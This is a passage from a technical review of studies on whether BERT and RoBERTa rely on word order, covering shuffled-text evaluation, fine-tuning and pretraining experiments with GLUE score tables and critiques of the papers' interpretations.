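| Examples with more than a third accepted | 79.4% | about 48% | 90.6% |
| Average share accepted, originally correct | 70.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Average share accepted, originally wrong | 38.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

On average, RoBERTa gave the right label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions of examples it had originally got right. That is roughly midway between the share expected from guessing and the 100% expected from a model that ignores word order. For examples it had originally got wrong, the average was 38.3%, whereas a model that ignores word order would have repeated its mistake every time. So word order did affect RoBERTa's answers, and shuffling corrected some mistakes as well as causing others. For more than a tenth of the examples,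 RoBERTa labelled all 100 shuffled versions correctly.

Together these figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on fully shuffled MNLI pairs (0.906 × 70.7% from the examples originally right, plus 3 points from those originally wrong). RoBERTa therefore kept a little under three fifths of its advantage over the majority baseline of about 35%. Phrases like "largely insensitive to word order" tend to obscure this considerable loss.

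The studies' results probably differ partly because the researchers shuffled different amounts of the input. Gupta and colleagues shuffled only the second text of each MNLI pair, and the larger RoBERTa model kept 81.9% of its answers. Sinha and colleagues shuffled both texts and got 70.7% with the same size of model, although the two teams also selected different examples. Sinha and colleagues confirmed that models accept more shuffled versions when only the second text is shuffled. The intact text can help a great deal. For example, if two questions say nearly the same thing, the intact one also shows how the shuffled words of the other belong together.

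Sinha and colleagues then asked whether the models accepted the shuffled versions in which some neighbouring words had stayed together by chance. They scored each version by how many adjacent pairs of the original it preserved. Acceptance rose with this score, and it kept rising when they joined a quarter, a half or three quarters of the words together before shuffling. But the transformer models still accepted 66% of versions in the lowest band, where almost no pairs survived, so most of the correct answers don't depend on preserved pairs.

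Two experts in the task also labelled 200 shuffled pairs, and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked shuffled versions that it labelled correctly. The expert who got 58% right did far better than chance, so shuffled pairs do contain evidence that a patient human reader can use.

### A label that fits nonsense

Several of these tasks have a label that fits gibberish reasonably well. A scrambled statement doesn't follow from anything, so "not entailment" is a defensible answer to a shuffled RTE example. Pham and colleagues call this the reject option. But a model that rejects all shuffled text keeps its original answer on every example that was already negative, so half of its answers are counted as stable.

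If shuffling only ever turned positive answers into negative ones, the sensitivity score on a balanced set would equal the share of positive answers that changed. RTE's score of 0.49 would then mean that shuffling made the models label about half of the entailments as non-entailments, even though 76% of all answers stayed the same.

When Pham and colleagues shuffled the input of RoBERTa on QNLI, positive answers changed to negative more often than the reverse, but most positive answers did not change. Of 2,500 positive examples, 1,776 (71%) kept their label through five different shuffles. The figure for both labels together was 79.6%, which implies about 88% for the negative examples.

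Two other results show that the reject option can't be the main explanation. SST-2 has no such label, since a sentence must be positive or negative, but it is still among the more stable tasks. Gupta and colleagues also built pairs in which the second text was the first with its words in alphabetical order. RoBERTa could have rejected these pairs, but it called 93.5% of them paraphrases on QQP and 96.8% on MRPC.

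In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) included TREC-6, a task that sorts questions into six categories by whether they ask for a person, a location, a number and so on. None of these labels naturally fits nonsense. They shuffled only examples that the model had classified correctly. BERT kept 83.0% of its answers on SST-2 but only 66.5% on TREC-6. Accounting for guessing shrinks the difference, because a random answer matches the old one half the time with two labels and about a sixth of the time with six. The sensitivity score is 0.34 for SST-2 and, if all six labels are equally likely guesses, 0.40 for TREC-6.

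Simpler networks in that study were even less sensitive to word order. A convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, kept 93.3% of its answers on SST-2, and a recurrent network kept 92.2%. Sinha and colleagues also found that older networks were less affected by shuffling than RoBERTa. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on MNLI, where a recurrent model averaged 74% agreement over their reorderings, compared with 82% for RoBERTa. These results don't settle whether transformers use word order more or less than older networks, but they show that the insensitivity is not unique to transformers.

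BERT can learn to detect shuffling, so an inability to do so does not explain why it often keeps its answer when the words are shuffled. When Taware and colleagues added a "shuffled" label to the SST-2 training data, BERT identified 98% of the shuffled test sentences, while its accuracy on intact ones stayed at about 92%. The recurrent network identified only a third of the shuffled sentences. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, however, does little to train BERT to change its answer when a sentence is scrambled.

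### Which sentences survive

Pham and colleagues' data suggest that shuffling rarely changes the model's answer for most sentences but often does for a minority. Their RoBERTa model kept an average of 84.3% of its SST-2 answers after one shuffle, and 65% stayed the same through all five shuffles. If every answer had the same independent chance of changing on each shuffle, only 43% would have stayed the same through all five (0.843⁵).

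Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, looked for what distinguishes the fragile sentences. Their idea was that word order is often redundant. Shuffle "Sam throws the rock" and a reader can still tell who threw what, because rocks don't throw people. Shuffle "Sam beats John" and nobody can say who won. They measured this redundancy for a sentence s and its shuffled version t as

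pmi(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

where p(s) is the probability a language model gives the sentence on its own, and q(s | t) is the probability that a second model, trained to unscramble Wikipedia sentences, gives it after reading the shuffled words. A high value means that the words largely determine their own order. As a check, the unscrambling model restored 94.8% of sentences like the one about the rock and 50.6% of those like "Sam beats John", about what a coin toss between the two names would give.

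They then tested whether RoBERTa's answers were more stable on sentences with higher values. Across seven tasks the estimated effect was positive (1.87 on the scale of their regression), but the interval ran from −0.09 to 3.67, so the effect is less certain than they suggest in their summary. The differences between tasks are more striking. Stability hardly depended on how recoverable the word order was in SST-2 and MRPC, but it depended strongly on this in BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and COPA, which asks which of two alternatives goes with a premise. On RTE, the sentences whose order was least recoverable kept their labels at close to a chance rate.

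This makes two explanations of stability plausible. A classifier may never have used word order, which fits SST-2, or it may use order when it is available and infer the likely arrangement when it isn't. The correlation can't distinguish between them, because sentences whose order is easy to restore also have meanings that are clear from the words alone. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) gives a linguistic reason to expect high averages under either explanation. Word meanings usually make clear who did what to whom, so a model without word order should fail only in the remaining cases, which will be rare in a benchmark of ordinary sentences.

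### Newer models

Recent work has extended test-time shuffling to longer texts and to generative language models. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) shuffled whole sentences in posts given to BERT and to MentalBERT, a BERT variant for mental-health text. Shuffling made no meaningful difference to accuracy on some test sets. On others, accuracy changed significantly, and it changed more when sentences moved between posts than within one. Moving sentences between posts also changes which words a post contains, so only shuffling within posts tests the effect of order.

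*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) tested generative models by shuffling the words of two facts supplied with a question, and found minimal effect on the answers. It offers the same two explanations as above, that the models match words between the facts and the question or that they restore the word order internally.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models shuffled reasoning text for problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and measured how often they could still extract the answer. When the words were shuffled, the models succeeded 62% to 90% of the time. When the words were replaced with random ones of similar frequency, success fell to between 0% and 3%. Shuffling the smaller units that the models read, which breaks words apart, was almost as harmful, with one model falling to 1.3% and another to 3.3%. Extracting an answer from a worked solution is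 very different from classifying a review, but these results show that shuffling word pieces can do much more harm than shuffling whole words.

### Filling in a missing word

Shuffling does much more damage when BERT fills in missing words, which is its main task before fine-tuning. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested this with 34 two-sentence items from research on human reading. In one item, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the next sentence says he enjoyed nothing more than a good game of something. The missing word is "football", which the reader can infer from the first sentence.

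Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence and left the second intact. The larger BERT model's first guess was right for 35.3% of the items before shuffling and 17.4% after. Counting an item as correct if the expected word was among the top five guesses, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 39.2%. With so few items, the first drop amounts to about six answers, but each figure for shuffled text averages 100 shuffles, and the smaller BERT model showed similar drops. The items the model still got right after shuffling tended to contain a giveaway such as "touchdown" or, for chess, "checkmate".

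In another of Ettinger's tests, which resembles the noun swap, BERT had to complete "which customer the waitress had" and "which waitress the customer had". The larger pretrained model usually distinguished the two orders, but often only slightly. Across 88 such contexts, it gave the fitting verb (here "served") a higher probability in the correct order than in the reversed one 86.4% of the time, but by more than one percentage point only 43.2% of the time.

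Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, ran a harsher version on two multilingual BERT-type models, with about 300 sentences each in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. They hid one content word and shuffled the entire sentence, including the gap, so the gap lost its original neighbours. Accuracy at predicting the hidden word fell to nearly zero in all five languages, and the right word was rarely among the top five guesses. Shuffling only the content words, with words like "the" and "of" kept in place, lowered accuracy less, but still by a lot.

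The same pretrained network can depend heavily on word order when it fills in a missing word and very little when it classifies sentiment. To fill a gap, it chooses one word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and both the grammar around the gap and the roles of the nouns narrow the choice. A sentiment classifier chooses between two labels, and a single adjective may be enough to decide.

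## Fine-tuning the classifier on shuffled text

When a classifier mislabels a text only after its words are shuffled at test time, the shuffling may have removed information the classifier needed, or the input may simply be unfamiliar. Fine-tuning on shuffled text largely rules out unfamiliarity, but the resulting score measures how much of the task a model can do from the words alone, not what a normally trained classifier relies on.

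If a model scores well on shuffled text, the words are enough for the task without their original order. A low score is weaker evidence that the order is needed, because a different model or a better training run might get more out of the same words.

### BERT without word order

Hessel and Schofield fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the GLUE tasks for six passes through the data, reshuffling the text on each pass so that the models could not memorise a particular order. They gave each test text one fixed random order. They tuned the training settings on the validation data, whereas Drissi and colleagues had reused settings tuned on normal text.

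The table shows the test scores that Hessel and Schofield reported. The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA, which uses Matthews correlations multiplied by 100. The second column gives the scores of a much simpler model that averages fixed, pretrained word vectors from a set called GloVe.

| Task | GloVe average | BERT, shuffled | BERT, normal | RoBERTa, shuffled | RoBERTa, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
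| QQP | 79.1 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| MNLI | 56.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| QNLI | 72.1 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 95.8 |
| MRPC | 73.4 | 75.2 | 82.8 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| RTE | 54.1 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 58.8 | 69.9 |
| CoLA | 0.0 | 14.3 | 50.7 | 10.4 | 58.8 |

BERT loses 4.4 points on MNLI and QNLI, 5.9 on SST-2 and 8.0 on RTE. Shuffled BERT keeps about 90% of normal BERT's lead over the majority baseline on MNLI and QNLI, but only about half of it on RTE, using validation-set baselines as a rough guide. On CoLA, which is largely about word order, it loses 72% of its score.

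Hessel and Schofield write that no score outside CoLA falls by more than ten points. That is true of BERT, but RoBERTa loses 10.3 points on SST-2 and 11.1 on RTE. RoBERTa loses more than BERT on every task except QQP, and on SST-2 and RTE it scores lower than BERT does on shuffled text. Some of RoBERTa's loss may come from the preprocessing rather than the change in word order, because RoBERTa normally distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters and the shuffled texts had neither capitals nor punctuation.

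Even so, RoBERTa is far more accurate on shuffled MNLI pairs after training on them. When Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled both texts only at test time, its accuracy was about 67%, some 23 points below normal. With training on shuffled pairs, the loss is about 6 points. The two experiments used different sizes of RoBERTa and different selections of examples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the test-time loss on MNLI did not come from missing information. Either the shuffled input was too different from the text the model was trained on, or the model had learned to use word order when it could have managed without it.

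Training on shuffled text helps less on SST-2. The test-time results imply that RoBERTa is roughly 80% accurate on shuffled reviews, and fine-tuning on shuffled reviews raises that only to 85.5%, ten points below normal. Word order seems to carry some sentiment information that the model can't easily replace.

### Where the lead over simple models comes from

Neither the GloVe model nor shuffled BERT has access to word order, so word order can't explain why shuffled BERT scores 24 points higher on MNLI and 14 points higher on QNLI.

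One possible explanation is that BERT knows more about what words mean, since its pretraining is much richer. Another is that BERT can combine words. In an average, each word contributes the same vector regardless of the rest of the text, whereas BERT can connect "never" with "boring" wherever they occur, or match a word in one text with a related word in the other. This is the order-free global evidence described at the start, which no shuffle removes.

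On MNLI, the gain from the GloVe average to shuffled BERT is more than five times the gain from shuffled to normal BERT. For sentiment, the two gains are nearly equal, at 6.7 and 5.9 points, and on RTE the second is larger. So "BERT barely needs word order" is a fair summary for only some of these tasks.

One complication is that the order of a sentence can often be worked out from its words, as Chen and colleagues' unscrambling model showed. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) built a search procedure that starts from a random order, cuts the sentence at a few points, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the new order if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. On a set of newspaper sentences, the orders it found were on average slightly more probable under GPT-2 than the originals. Shuffling lowered scores on nearly all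 the GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent when the procedure reordered the shuffled words first.

So a good score on shuffled text doesn't prove that the task can be done without word order. Sinha and colleagues object, though, that a model can recover only the most likely order this way, while syntax is about the order the writer actually used. A model that always guesses the more likely order will be wrong whenever the writer meant the other one, as in a story where the mouse chases the cat.

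### Which sentences suffer

GLUE includes a diagnostic set of sentence pairs sorted by linguistic phenomenon into 33 categories. Scores are again correlations, where 0 is guessing. Shuffled BERT had the most trouble with double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", scoring −4.3 compared with 31.7 for normal BERT. On quantifiers (the difference between sympathy for "all" and for "some" of the victims), the score fell from 61.8 to 46.1. It also fell on temporal logic, such as who left before whom, but normal BERT scored only 8.0 there, which left little room for a drop.

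The results for the broader groups of categories are more puzzling. The score for predicate-argument structure, which covers who did what to whom, only fell from 39.2 to 39.1, though this group ought to depend on word order more than almost anything else. The largest drop, from 39.7 to 31.5, was in lexical semantics, which concerns the meanings of words. Perhaps normal BERT wasn't using word order to work out who did what. With so many categories, some of the changes are probably also noise.

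These results all concern GLUE. Hessel and Schofield also cite earlier work on multiple-choice reading comprehension, in which shuffling the words of both passage and question cut BERT's accuracy on one dataset from 63% to 41%. Always guessing the same answer scores 33%, so BERT lost most of its advantage over that baseline. Ravishankar and colleagues also found various tasks outside GLUE that require word order.

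### Medical transcripts

Hessel and Schofield also tested three kinds of sensitive text, because their practical interest was in archives that can release only word counts. On offensive social media posts, which averaged 23 words, shuffling lowered BERT's score from 84.1 to 83.4. Its accuracy at classifying Reddit posts as controversial or not fell from 65.2% to 64.1%. They describe the loss as less than 1% on every task, which understates it, since RoBERTa lost 3.6 points on the Reddit posts.

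Shuffling improved accuracy at sorting medical transcripts into 40 categories, from 30.1% to 34.3% for BERT and from 31.5% to 34.9% for RoBERTa. The gain may come from truncation rather than from shuffled text being easier to understand. The transcripts average 578 words and BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, so a typical transcript gets cut off. If the cut came after the shuffle, as the order of the preprocessing steps suggests, the unshuffled input contained only the opening of a long transcript, while the shuffled input contained a random sample of words from all of it.

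The simple models fit this explanation. They have no length limit, and one that averages word vectors scored 39.4%, higher than every version of BERT and RoBERTa. This result probably reflects input length more than word order, but it does suggest that text beyond the opening helps classification even when word order is ignored.

### Training on shuffled text, testing on normal text

Gupta and colleagues turned their earlier test around. They fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and evaluated it on normal ones. Accuracy was 84.6% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on normal text, 92.0% compared with 94.0% on SST-2, and 84.8% compared with 89.5% on MRPC. On SNLI, the loss was a little over one point. (For QQP, the paper gives the normally trained model 90.7% in one table and 94.0% in another. Depending on which is right, training on shuffled text either helped or hurt,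 so that comparison is best ignored.)

Gupta and colleagues say that models trained on shuffled text perform nearly as well as those trained on normal text, and conclude that models do not use the right kind of evidence. The first claim is reasonable, although the error rate on SST-2 rises by about a third, from 6% to 8%. The conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which did not test what a model learns from normal text.

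Sinha and colleagues used the same design and described the results less favourably. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on every other dataset, though it stayed above 80% on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. It fell most on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset in which the two sentences of each pair share most of their words, partly because its makers created some pairs by swapping words.

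Some of those drops reflect the switch from shuffled to normal text rather than a need for word order. Sinha and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model pretrained on shuffled text. After fine-tuning on shuffled examples, it did better on normal CoLA, MRPC and RTE sentences than the normally pretrained model. They suggest that normal pretraining teaches a model to represent shuffled and intact sentences very differently, so that what it learns from one transfers poorly to the other.

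RoBERTa fine-tuned on shuffled text scored higher on normal sentences in Gupta and colleagues' experiment than on shuffled ones in Hessel and Schofield's. The scores were 92.0% and 85.5% on SST-2, 84.8% and 76.6% on MRPC, and 84.6% and 81.1% on MNLI. A pure bag-of-words classifier would score the same on both kinds of text. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluation sets differ and Hessel and Schofield removed capitals and punctuation. Still, the most likely explanation is that RoBERTa benefits from normal word order at test time even when it was fine-tuned only on shuffled text. It would have to have learned this in pretraining.

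### Teaching a model to notice disorder

Researchers who saw insensitivity to shuffling as a defect tried to correct it through training. Pham and colleagues added a task before the usual fine-tuning. They took the sentences of a GLUE task, swapped two random words in half of them, and trained RoBERTa to tell the real sentences from the altered ones, which it did with about 95% accuracy on new sentences. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on the GLUE task.

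The table compares Pham and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa with the average of five models that had the extra training. Sensitivity is their earlier score for a full shuffle at test time, where 1 means the model is guessing.

| Task | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, extra training | Normal-text accuracy, ordinary | Normal-text accuracy, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | 72.2% | 73.2% |
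| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

Sensitivity to word order rose by half on SST-2 and nearly doubled on RTE and QNLI. (The paper prints the RTE change as "+189%", but a rise from 0.38 to 0.72 is an increase of 89%.) Accuracy on normal text barely changed. The largest gain, on RTE, amounts to about three of the 277 validation examples, and the other gains are under 0.15 points. Even so, Pham and colleagues take the gains as a sign that sensitivity to word order improves performance.

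Two classifiers can be equally accurate on normal text while one is twice as sensitive to shuffling as the other. So the sensitivity score doesn't measure how much word order a task requires, and it isn't a reliable measure of how much word order a classifier uses on ordinary sentences. The extra training may have changed how the model reads sentences in general, or it may have taught the model to detect scrambled text without changing how it classifies normal sentences.

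Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained RoBERTa to assign it to examples altered in any of their nine ways. The model then identified between 95% and 99.8% of altered examples, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on normal text fell by 1.9 points on MNLI, 1.3 on SST-2, and less than one point on the other three datasets.

They also tried two alternatives. Rejecting any example on which the ordinary model's confidence fell below a threshold caught only 36% of altered SST-2 sentences. Training the model to be unsure about altered text worked much better, lowering average agreement with its original answers to 35%. BERT, a large pretrained model, learned the "shuffled" label that Taware and colleagues added with almost no loss of accuracy on normal text. For their small networks trained from scratch, adding the label lowered normal-text accuracy on SST-2 by nearly eight points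 for the convolutional network and twelve for the recurrent one.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, applied the same idea to chunk shuffles. For every normal training example, they added one shuffled in chunks of one, two or three words and labelled it invalid. A BERT model trained this way on MNLI rejected 99% of pairs whose first text was fully shuffled and about 95% of those shuffled in chunks of three. It wrongly rejected 1.4% of normal pairs. On ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task, which it had not been trained on, the model rejected at least 99.8% of pairs whose first text was shuffled, whatever the chunk size.

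One of their tests used HANS, a set of normal, grammatical sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The nurse beside the judge smiled" contains the words "the judge smiled" in sequence, but it doesn't follow that the judge smiled. On pairs of this kind, ordinary BERT was correct 0.6% of the time, and the model trained with the extra label 38.1%. On a related kind of pair, accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 11.5%. None of these sentences is shuffled, so the training changed how the model handled normal text, beyond teaching it to detect shuffled text. But the model was still wrong most of the time, and it became less accurate on some pairs where the shared words pointed to the right answer.

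Training can't make a model much more sensitive to text it hardly needs. In SWAG, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a short passage, and a model can choose correctly 60% of the time without seeing the passage's first sentence. Even after the extra training, shuffling that sentence made little difference, while shuffling the endings reduced accuracy almost to chance.

Training on a preliminary task does not always carry over to the final task. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also trained BERT to separate intact from shuffled Wikipedia sentences before using it in a system that answers numerical questions about a passage. The system still gave the same answers when the questions were shuffled. Pham and colleagues' version may have worked because they took their altered sentences from the target task itself, but the final tasks in the two studies were also very different.

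### Keeping the order and replacing the words

In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2022) replaced each word in a dataset with another word from its vocabulary, using the same replacement every time the word appeared. This is the reverse of shuffling, because it changes the words but preserves their order. For example, "The worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". They then fine-tuned BERT on the altered training set and tested it on text with the same substitutions.

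The table gives the scores when each substitute was about as common as the word it replaced. SST-3 is the film review task with a third, neutral label. The bag-of-words classifier is a simple model trained on normal English.

| Task | BERT, normal text | BERT, words replaced | Bag of words, normal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SNLI | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
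| MRPC | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The scores were one to four points lower when the substitutes were drawn at random from the vocabulary. Scores fell more on tasks that require a label for every word. BERT's score fell from 0.97 to 0.86 for identifying parts of speech and from 0.95 to 0.74 for finding names.

These scores and Hessel and Schofield's results show that a sufficiency test can tell us little about what a normal classifier relies on. BERT does well on QNLI without word order and fairly well without the original words. The second result doesn't mean that an ordinary QNLI classifier ignores which words it reads, so the first is not good evidence that it ignores their order.

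Wu and colleagues argue that because the enciphered examples are meaningless, success on them casts doubt on whether success on normal text shows understanding. But a consistent cipher preserves associations that a model can relearn from the labelled examples. If "dull" always becomes "lamp", then "lamp" predicts a negative review just as well as "dull" did, and a word shared by two questions is still shared after replacement. The model does lose the link between the words and what it learned about them in pretraining.

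Relearning is only part of the explanation, though, because something in pretraining helps even when the word meanings are wrong. On the classification tasks, the pretrained BERT did better on enciphered text than a BERT with random starting weights. It didn't appear to do this by breaking the cipher, since Wu and colleagues found little trace of the original words in its internal vectors.

The experiment also partly explains BERT's lead over simple models. A bag-of-words classifier retrained on a one-to-one cipher would score the same as before, because it uses no prior information about word meanings. BERT fine-tuned on the cipher beats it by 18 points on SNLI and 20 on QNLI, even though its knowledge of English vocabulary is largely useless there. Much of BERT's advantage on these tasks must therefore come from relating words to one another, either within a text or between the two texts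 in a pair. The cipher preserves both word order and co-occurrence, so the experiment can't show which of the two BERT relies on to relate words.

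## Pretraining on shuffled text before fine-tuning

BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained on a huge amount of normally ordered English, so they may have learned about word order before any of the tests described so far. Sinha and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the models on normal text, so the labelled examples for each task were the first normally ordered sentences the models were trained on.

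The researchers pretrained RoBERTa models with 125 million parameters on five versions of 16 gigabytes of text from books and Wikipedia. They left one version in normal order and shuffled the other four within each sentence, in chunks of 1, 2, 3 or 4 words. For each version, they pretrained three models from different random starting weights. Each model took up to three days on 64 graphics processors.

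Four more models served as controls. The "no positions" model was pretrained on normal text but had no position embeddings in pretraining or fine-tuning, making it a pure bag-of-words model. The "frequency only" model was pretrained on words drawn at random according to how common they are, so a word's neighbours carried no information about it. The "wide shuffle" model was pretrained on text whose words were mixed across stretches of up to 512 word pieces. The "untrained" model was fine-tuned from random weights, with no pretraining.

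The table gives accuracy on the validation sets, except for CoLA, where it gives correlations multiplied by 100.

| Pretraining | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | PAWS | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.5 |
| Chunks of 4 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 35.3 |
| Chunks of 3 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 83.8 | 40.8 |
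| Chunks of 2 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 50.8 |
| Full shuffle | 89.1 | 68.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 31.1 |
| Wide shuffle | 85.0 | 56.1 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 12.5 |
| No positions | 77.6 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 2.4 |
| Frequency only | 66.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 0.9 |
| Untrained | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 8.1 |

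### How much co-occurrence explains

On the seven tasks scored by accuracy, the fully shuffled model finished 3.3 points below the normal one on average, and the model pretrained on chunks of four finished 1.3 points below. The untrained model was 21.3 points below. Measured this way, pretraining on fully shuffled text gave about 84% of the benefit of normal pretraining. The share was 98% on QQP but only 72% on SST-2, where even an untrained model reaches 82% and a gap of three points is therefore larger than it looks. (The CoLA scores are too erratic to compare. The normal model's varied between runs with a standard deviation of 21 points.)

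The frequency-only model gained less than three points over the untrained one, so most of the benefit comes from learning which words tend to share a sentence rather than which words are common. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining succeeds mostly because models learn "higher-order" co-occurrence, meaning patterns that involve several words at once. They describe BERT as a descendant of word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words near it. BERT is close to a version of word2vec that uses the whole sentence instead of a small window and layers of attention instead of a simple product of vectors.

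This claim concerns scores after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the shuffled models handled normal English badly. On normal sentences, the normal model had a perplexity of 2.1, roughly equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words at each gap, while the fully shuffled model's perplexity was above 200. When choosing between a singular and a plural verb (as in "the keys to the cabinet are"), the normal model was correct 91% of the time and the fully shuffled model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

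Fine-tuning makes up for much of this. Even on PAWS, whose sentence pairs are nearly identical, the model pretrained on fully shuffled sentences reached 89.7% accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the PAWS test sentences, its accuracy fell to 62.9%, so it was using word order. It had probably learned this largely from the labelled PAWS examples. They also found that normally pretrained models learned the tasks from fewer examples, with the largest advantage on PAWS, so accuracy after fine-tuning on a large dataset can understate the benefit of ordered pretraining.

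Normal pretraining also makes the finished classifier more sensitive to word order. Shuffling the MNLI test pairs lowered the normally pretrained classifier's accuracy from 86.1% to 68.1%, while the classifier pretrained on shuffled text fell from 82.6% to 76.7%. On QNLI, the losses were 11.4 and 1.8 points. Part of this difference must come from familiarity, since the second classifier was trained on shuffled sentences throughout pretraining. Even so, both had the same fine-tuning data and similar accuracy on normal text, so an ordinary classifier may rely on word order from pretraining even though a classifier can do well without it.

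### Why positions help when the order is random

The model pretrained on fully shuffled text beat the model without position embeddings by about 14 points on average. If word order in the shuffled text were pure noise, position embeddings should have been nearly useless.

Some of that gap isn't due to word order. In text shuffled within sentences, a word's position still shows roughly which sentence it belongs to, whereas a model without positions receives up to 512 word pieces as a single bag. RoBERTa also lacks the vector BERT uses to mark the first and second text, so without positions it has no information about which text of a pair a word came from. The wide shuffle, meant to test the effect of the larger bag, scored 9.9 points below normal pretraining, roughly midway between the full shuffle and the model without positions.

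Ravishankar and colleagues proposed a further explanation, that the shuffled text still contained information about order. They first tested whether the shuffled model kept track of positions. They gave normal sentences to the pretrained models, without any fine-tuning, then took the final vectors of two words and trained a linear classifier to decide which word came first. The ranges below cover training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 word pairs. The last column shows how well a second linear model predicted a word's position, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average position.

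| Model | Which word came first | Predicting position (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80–82% | 0.68 |
| Full shuffle | 65–72% | 0.60 |
| No positions | 50–53% | 0.03 |

They take this as evidence that the shuffled model holds substantial information about the original order. But the test sentences were in normal order and the input included position embeddings, so the probe could recover positions even if the model had learned nothing about English word order, such as that subjects usually precede verbs. The result does show that the shuffled model carries positions through all twelve layers, which would be unlikely if they had been useless in pretraining.

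### Three leaks

The most obvious leak of order information occurs because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into word pieces. The pieces of "flightless" therefore stayed side by side in every shuffled sentence. When pretraining hides "less", the piece just before it is an excellent clue. Using that clue requires learning which positions are neighbours, so a model without position information cannot use it.

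Ravishankar and colleagues pretrained very small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences, shuffled either before or after words were split into subword pieces. Shuffling before the split left a clearer trace of distance in the position embeddings. In the full-size shuffled model, attention also favoured adjacent positions from the first layer on. The small models probably exaggerate how much order information survives shuffling, since their vocabulary of only 5,000 pieces must have split many more words.

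Chance overlap in short sentences is another source, and requiring every word to move makes it more common in the shortest ones. A four-word sentence keeps 30% of its pairs on average, compared with 25% under an unrestricted shuffle. Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap on a million sentences with BLEU-2, a score that combines matching single words with matching pairs. The full shuffle scored 0.49. Since all the single words match, this means about a quarter of the pairs do too, on the usual definition of the score (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

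The least obvious leak remains even when the shuffle comes after the split. Some words occur mostly in short sentences, as "thank" does in "thank you", so a word can indicate how near the end of the sentence is. To test whether a model can learn something about position from this alone, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on random words. When they drew the words for all sentences from the same pool, the position embeddings showed no structure. They then divided the vocabulary in two and drew 80% of the words in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. This time the position embeddings showed structure, even though the text still had no word order.

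The model learns different things from these leaks. Chance overlap preserves real English word pairs. From intact words and sentence length, the model mostly learns that neighbouring positions belong together. This doesn't show it who did what to whom, but probably makes that easier to learn during fine-tuning. The surviving order information is largely local, so the experiment can't rule out that short word groups contributed to the good scores.

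Sinha and colleagues had considered a different leak. They had shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, which might have let the model learn to undo the shuffle. Varying the seeds changed the scores by less than half a point on six tasks and raised PAWS by 2.3 points, so the shared seed did not explain the results.

It is still unclear how much the three leaks affect the scores, because neither team reports fine-tuning a full-size model pretrained on text shuffled after the split. The lower scores from the wide shuffle fit both teams' explanations, because mixing words across 512 pieces removes nearly all chance overlap and the link with sentence length, but also the information about which words share a sentence.

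### Tasks where the gap is larger

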